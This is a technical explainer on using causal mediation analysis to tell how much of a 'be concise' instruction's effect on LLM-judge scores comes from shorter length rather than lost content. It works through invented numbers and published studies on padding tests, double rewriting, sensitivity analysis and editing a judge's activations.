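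| Natural indirect effect | E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] | With the instruction in place, how much does the change in length alter the score? |

The company's ablation measures the total effect. The controlled direct effect goes back to a 1986 paper by the epidemiologist James Robins, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015). The length-controlled win rate is an attempt to estimate the controlled direct effect with the length difference set to zero.

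In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001), Pearl explains the difference between controlled and natural direct effects with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. The controlled direct effect is the drug's benefit when every patient takes the same prescribed amount of aspirin. The natural direct effect is its benefit when each patient takes whatever aspirin they would have taken without the drug.

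Natural and controlled direct effects can differ completely. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only while she is on a drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on her is zero, because without the drug she takes no aspirin, but its controlled direct effect with aspirin fixed at one tablet is not zero.

The controlled effect is useful to a company whose answers have to fit a 120-word window anyway and that wants to know whether "be concise" improves them. The natural effect is useful for Pearl's example, in which the drug's manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if it stopped causing headaches. The support company could use it to find out whether the instruction would still lower the score if it stopped shortening the answers.

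The indirect effect in the last row of the table keeps the instruction on, as in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), so the natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Pearl's indirect effect keeps the instruction off and changes only the length. Under his definitions, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total in a linear model, but not in general.

Both natural effects contain Y(1, M(0)), the score of an answer written under the instruction but as long as it would have been without it. In a drug trial, researchers don't know M(0) for the patients who took the drug, since they can rarely test the same person both ways. The company can run every question with and without the instruction, so it knows both lengths, apart from random variation between runs. But it still can't measure Y(1, M(0)), because it has no 300-word answer written under "be concise"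 to score.

It isn't clear what a concise answer lengthened to 300 words would look like. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) points out that a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if someone can say how to carry out the intervention. A concise answer can reach 300 words through repetition, extra facts or longer sentences, and a judge might score the three results very differently. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, explain that the notation assumes the outcome depends on the mediator's value and not on how that value came about. This assumption is much less reasonable for a length of 300 words than for a dose of two aspirin tablets.

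### The linear version

If all the effects are straight lines, two regressions are enough:

M = i₁ + aT + error

Y = i₂ + c′T + bM + error

Here a is the number of words the instruction adds or removes, b is the number of points per word among answers written under the same prompt, and c′ is the direct effect. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

total = c′ + ab

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company tests another instruction, "answer briefly, without headings." The average answer drops from 300 words to 150, so a = −150. Under either prompt, each extra word is associated with a score 0.006 points higher, and the direct effect is −0.2. The total effect is −0.2 + (−150 × 0.006) = −1.1, of which −0.9 passes through length.

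The direct effect of −0.2 includes anything the instruction changed other than length, so it may reflect only missing headings rather than a loss of quality.

The −0.9 is length bias, and the −0.2 the true result, only if longer texts earned their extra points for length alone. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025), a paper on getting models to hit length targets, makes a correction that relies on the same assumption. It regresses judge scores on method, model and length, sets the length coefficient to zero, and describes the adjusted scores as free from length bias.

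The choice of length measure can change even the sign of b, as it did for the job interviews that De Baer and colleagues studied.

#### Two correct answers from one dataset

The second equation assumes that an extra word changes the score by the same amount under both prompts. An extra word probably matters more in a short answer, and Imai and colleagues show how to allow for this by adding a T × M term.

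Suppose each word adds 0.006 points in the ordinary answers and 0.008 in the brief ones. The 150 missing words then lower the score by 0.9 points at the ordinary rate or 1.2 at the brief rate. The total effect is −1.1 either way, so the direct effect is −0.2 using the ordinary rate and +0.1 using the brief rate. Both are correct. The −0.2 is the instruction's direct effect at brief lengths, and the +0.1 is its direct effect at ordinary lengths, which is the natural direct effect in the table. A company that reports only one should say which one.

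### What randomising the instruction leaves open

Reading ab as a causal effect requires an assumption that Imai and colleagues call sequential ignorability. Its first part is that nothing unmeasured affects both whether an answer gets the instruction and the answer's length or score. The company meets this condition by running every question with and without the instruction.

The second part is that nothing unmeasured affects both length and score among comparable answers written under the same prompt. Length would have to be as good as random among these answers, but the company assigned only the instruction.

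The estimate of b will be too low if hard questions get long, poor answers, and too high if the model writes long, good answers on topics it knows well. The company can remove both problems by comparing only answers to the same question. This works best with several answers per question under each prompt, because length then varies while the question and the instruction stay the same.

Differences in content can still be mistaken for effects of length. Suppose one of two brief answers to the refund question mentions the app-store exception and is 25 words longer. Mentioning the exception raises both the length and the score, but the regression attributes the higher score to the 25 extra words.

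Content is an especially difficult confounder because the instruction changes it too. Imai and colleagues explain that adding such a variable to the regression isn't enough to identify the indirect effect. The analyst also needs a further assumption, such as that the instruction's direct effect is the same at every length. Other researchers have called that assumption "very restrictive and unrealistic".

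The definition of the direct effect can also be ambiguous. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* discusses a case where a third variable makes it unclear whether the direct effect starts before or after that variable. The company faces a similar choice if the instruction makes the model drop the exception, which shortens the answer. The lost exception could count towards either the direct effect or the effect of length. More data won't settle this, because it depends on what the company means by an effect of length.

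#### How far off could the estimate be?

A sensitivity analysis asks how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to change the conclusion. Imai and colleagues use ρ, the correlation between the errors in the two regressions. If nothing unmeasured affects both length and score, ρ is zero. The data contain no information about ρ, so the analyst tries a range of values:

indirect effect = a (s_Y / s_M) [r − ρ √((1 − r²) / (1 − ρ²))]

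Here s_Y and s_M are the standard deviations of score and length among answers written under the same prompt, and r is the correlation between score and length. If s_Y is 1 point and s_M is 60 words for the brief answers, a slope of 0.006 corresponds to r = 0.36.

| Assumed ρ | Effect through length | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −1.38 | +0.28 |
| 0 | −0.90 | −0.20 |
| 0.2 | −0.42 | −0.68 |
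| 0.36 | 0 | −1.10 |

A correlation of only 0.2 cuts the effect through length by more than half. A correlation of that size could easily arise if the model writes longer and better answers about topics it knows well.

For comparison, Imai and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The public-order report made viewers more concerned about order, which lowered their tolerance for the rally by an estimated 0.51 points on a seven-point scale. That estimate would change sign only if ρ were below −0.68, so it is considerably more robust than the company's.

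This analysis covers only causes that exist before the treatment, such as question difficulty, so it doesn't cover facts that the instruction removed.

### Length bias and lost content

The padding test supplies what the regression lacks. Suppose the company pads its brief answers with words that add no content, and each added word earns 0.002 points. The effect then has three parts:

| Part | Calculation | Points |
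|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | c′ | −0.2 |
| Length bias | −150 × 0.002 | −0.3 |
| Content lost with the words | −150 × (0.006 − 0.002) | −0.6 |
| Total | | −1.1 |

Only a third of the −0.9 effect through length is bias. The judge deducted the other 0.6 points for content lost when the answers were shortened, and that deduction is correct if customers needed the content. A company should therefore discard only the bias, which leaves a loss of 0.8 points, and find out which facts are missing. If it discarded the whole −0.9, it would see a loss of only 0.2 and keep the instruction.

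The loss of 0.8 is the total effect measured in the ablation minus the length bias measured in the padding test, so it doesn't depend on the regression. The company needs the regression, with its doubtful assumption about unmeasured causes, only to divide the 0.8 into 0.2 and 0.6. If the slope of 0.006 is wrong, those two figures will be wrong too, but they will still add up to 0.8.

#### What the padding test assumes

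The padding test assumes that the padding adds no useful information. If it includes a useful detail, part of the 0.002 is a fair reward for that detail, and the company overestimates the bias.

This estimate also assumes that the judge scores padding the way it scores ordinary words. A judge might add 0.003 points per word for length and subtract 0.001 for repetition, which would also produce a net gain of 0.002 per padded word. The length bias would then be −0.45 instead of −0.3. Condensing the ordinary answers without dropping facts is a useful check because it removes repetition rather than adding it. If padding by 150 words raises the score by 0.3 points and condensing by 150 words lowers it by 0.45, the company can report the bias as a range from −0.45 to −0.3.

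This estimate also assumes that each word has the same effect across the whole range. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) builds its verbosity pairs by asking a language model to add a few explanatory or transitional phrases, which makes the answers only slightly longer. Such pairs are enough to detect a bias, but scaling the result up to 150 words is extrapolation.

Finally, the bias has to be the same whether or not the answers differ in quality, as it does when the company corrects a win rate with padded pairs.

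### A length adjustment in empathy scores

Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, applied a mediation-style length adjustment to a judge model's scores. The study tested whether editing a language model's internal activations can make its replies more or less empathetic. One experiment used Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. Jisun removed a direction in its activations associated with showing understanding of another person's experience. Gemma then answered 50 prompts, 40 of them from people seeking emotional support.

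For comparison, Jisun removed five random directions, one at a time, and had Gemma answer the same prompts. Those replies averaged 100 words, while the replies without the empathy direction averaged 66.

GPT-4o scored understanding and warmth separately from 1 to 7. A small classifier, trained on human labels, scored understanding from 0 to 2. The table shows how much lower the scores were than with the random directions:

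| Held fixed | GPT-4o, understanding | GPT-4o, warmth | Classifier, understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.40 | −0.24 | −0.20 |
| Length | −0.17 | −0.07 | −0.29 |
| Length and prompt | −0.13 | 0.00 | −0.19 |

GPT-4o gave 0.0067 more points for each additional word. The replies were 34 words shorter, and 34 × 0.0067 = 0.23, which is the difference between −0.40 and −0.17.

Jisun concludes that the drop in GPT-4o's score came largely from length. The central estimate supports this, since two thirds of the drop disappeared in the last row. But the 95% interval for the remaining −0.13 runs from −0.35 to +0.08, so the data are also consistent with most of the drop remaining.

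Jisun says GPT-4o rewards length, but the regression can't establish that, because the 34 missing words may have included the sentence that showed understanding. Jisun did not test this by padding the short replies, and acknowledges that the adjustment can't rule out other changes, such as the replies becoming less specific.

The classifier provides some evidence that the short replies showed less understanding. It reads only the first 64 tokens, so a longer reply has little chance to score higher because of its length, yet the short replies still scored lower. If they did show less understanding, adjusting GPT-4o's score for length probably removed part of a deserved penalty. The classifier is crude, though, and never chose the middle of its three levels in a test on 617 items. Six human raters couldn't resolve the question because they couldn't reliably identify the reply that showed more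 understanding, even in calibration pairs written to differ.

The drop in the classifier's scores first grew when Jisun adjusted for length, because the classifier scored shorter replies slightly higher. Brevity had offset part of the drop, as it would with a judge model that scores concise answers higher.

Jisun also notes that removing the direction almost always shortened the reply, so an estimate at equal length is partly extrapolation, as it is with a brevity instruction. The study edited activations instead of adding an instruction to the prompt, so it demonstrates the analysis but doesn't estimate the effect of "be concise".

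### Word count in a field experiment

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 388 employees of the retailer Gap wrote documents with Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. GPT-4o-mini scored each document three times, and the researchers used the median score.

In the first task, pairs of employees wrote a one-page plan for adopting AI in their department. Half the pairs had to follow a protocol: discuss the plan on a call, then ask Copilot to write a draft from the transcript. The other half worked however they liked. The protocol pairs scored an average of 10.7 out of 22, compared with 15.6 for the others, and their documents averaged 454 words, compared with 740.

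In the second task, employees worked alone on a response to three concerns about AI. One group had just had training that presented AI as a "thought partner", while the other had learned how to use Copilot's features. The researchers estimated how much of each difference passed through word count:

| Task | Total effect | Through word count | Direct effect | Share through word count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
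| Adoption plan | −4.96 | −1.61 | −3.34 | 33% |
| Response to concerns | +0.77 | +0.56 | +0.21 | 73% |

The 73% share is much less informative than it looks, because the total effect of 0.77 was not significantly different from zero and the interval for the direct effect ran from −0.90 to +1.37. If the direct effect had been −0.50, well within that interval, the total would have been 0.06 and the share more than 900%. About 68% of the documents also received full marks, so scores had little room to differ. It is safer to report the effect in points, with a margin of error, than as a percentage of an uncertain total.

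The 33% is better supported, with an interval from 18% to 53%, but it doesn't measure bias either. The rubric for the adoption plan gave up to 12 of its 22 points for opportunities and risks, and it credited describing each one, naming a system or stakeholder, and explaining the impact. A plan that did all this would be longer and would deserve more points. Farach and colleagues call the grader's sensitivity to length a bias, based partly on a correlation of 0.65 between score and word count, but they don't report testing whether padding raises scores.

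Farach and colleagues did compare GPT-4o-mini with trained raters, who double-rated 61 documents from both tasks without knowing which group had written them. GPT-4o-mini scored the documents about 4.9 points higher than the raters did, and this gap did not differ significantly between the groups. If the grader had over-rewarded length, the gap should have been wider for the group that wrote more. This is some evidence against a large bias. But the sample was small, and human raters may also favour longer documents, so Farach and colleagues go too far in concluding that grading error didn't distort their estimates.

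The researchers warn that their analysis assumes no unmeasured cause of both length and quality, which is hard to believe here. A pair that understood the task well would probably write more and score higher. The researchers calculated how strong such causes would have to be to explain away the remaining effect on the adoption plans. Under the usual assumption about how much of the variation in scores a complete model could explain, they would have to be 3.7 times as strong as word count, but only 0.65 times as strong if a complete model could predict every score exactly. Perfect prediction is unrealistic for noisy grades, but the result still depends on how much of the variation a complete model could explain, which nobody knows.

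The experiment had other problems. The group with the protocol worked in the afternoon, and the group without it worked in the morning. Also, 27% of the pairs with the protocol produced no plan, compared with 4% of the pairs without it.

### Rewriting an answer twice

Using a language model to pad or condense answers can introduce new errors into the estimated effect of length, because the model may also fix typos or change the tone. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, cancel many of these changes by rewriting twice. To measure how length affects a long answer's score, they have a model rewrite the answer as a short one and then rewrite the short one as a long one. They compare the scores of the two rewrites and leave out the original, so that both texts in the comparison have been through the rewriter.

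They tested this on film reviews by estimating how much beginning with a vowel changes a reward model's score. The effect should be zero, but they added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. In one example, the original with typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and corrected the typos unasked, which raised the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the vowel lowered the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives zero. As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

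A second test measured the effect of length on a classifier that rates how positive a review is. Its ratings should depend little on length. The researchers selected reviews so that the long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. As this link strengthened, a simple comparison of long and short reviews showed a growing effect of length, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models and found much smaller length effects than the simple comparison gave. They suggest that the length bias reported for reward models may be mainly an artefact of simple comparisons. Their result fits the worked example, in which most of the 0.006 points per word came from content. They tested reward models from 2024 or earlier, and prompted judges may behave differently.

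The method assumes that the rewriter's unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of length without interacting with it. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a model tends to drop facts when it shortens an answer and may add some when it expands one.

Starting from the long answers reduces this problem. If the first rewrite of the refund answer drops the app-store exception, the second can restore it only by guessing, so both rewrites lack it and the comparison is fair. Someone still has to check that the expansion added nothing new. Long answers are also the right starting point because the company wants to know what happens when it shortens them. Reber and colleagues warn that the effect of removing a feature from texts that have it can differ substantially from the effect of adding it to texts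 that don't.

The cost is modest. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost the researchers about $60.

### Crossing the instruction with length targets

Another approach is to assign the length as well as the instruction. Pearl notes that an experiment that randomises both the cause and the mediator can estimate the controlled direct effect without assuming that nothing unmeasured affects both length and score. The company could run all 200 questions with and without "be concise", and combine each version with a request for about 120, 210 or 300 words. That makes 1,200 answers. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

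| Length target | Without "be concise" | With "be concise" | Controlled direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 words | 7.0 | 7.2 | +0.2 |
| 210 words | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 300 words | 7.8 | 7.6 | −0.2 |

Here the instruction helps at 120 words, perhaps because it leads the model to cut filler before facts. But it does harm at 300 words, so no single direct effect describes the instruction.

Under further assumptions, the natural direct effect is an average of these figures, weighted by the share of answers written without the instruction that have each length. If a quarter of those answers have about 210 words and the rest about 300, the natural direct effect is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × (−0.2) = −0.15.

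Without the "be concise" instruction, scores fall by 0.8 from the 300-word target to the 120-word target. Question difficulty can't explain this drop, since every question appears at every target. Facts left out of the shorter answers could explain it, so the company still needs the padding test to find out how much of the 0.8 is bias.

The design has two practical weaknesses. Models miss length targets, so the company should compare all answers by assigned target, including those that missed it. Also, "be concise" and "write about 300 words" conflict, so the bottom row may reflect how the model handles contradictory instructions.

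### Mediation inside the judge

Some recent work applies mediation analysis to the internal workings of judge models. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports that, in tests of 41 judges, 82% of a bias effect was indirect, meaning that it passed through components of the judge's neural network. This figure doesn't measure how much of an instruction's effect passes through the answer's length.

The same work suggests a way to separate bias from content. The researchers found a direction in each judge's activations that represents length and removed it, much as Fein and colleagues did with reward models. This changed the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11.

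Editing the judge to ignore length resembles Pearl's idea of an effect as what remains when one path is switched off. The edit leaves the answers unchanged, so in principle the score still reflects every missing fact but not the length. A regression that holds length fixed also removes the effect of the content that came with the extra words.

Long answers tend to be informative, so the direction may represent informativeness as well as length, and removing it could make the judge less sensitive to omissions. The change of sign to −0.11 is a reason to check for overcorrection. The method also requires access to the judge's activations, which excludes judges that a company reaches through a commercial provider's interface. A company that tries the method should check that padding an answer no longer raises the edited judge's score and that removing a fact still lowers it.
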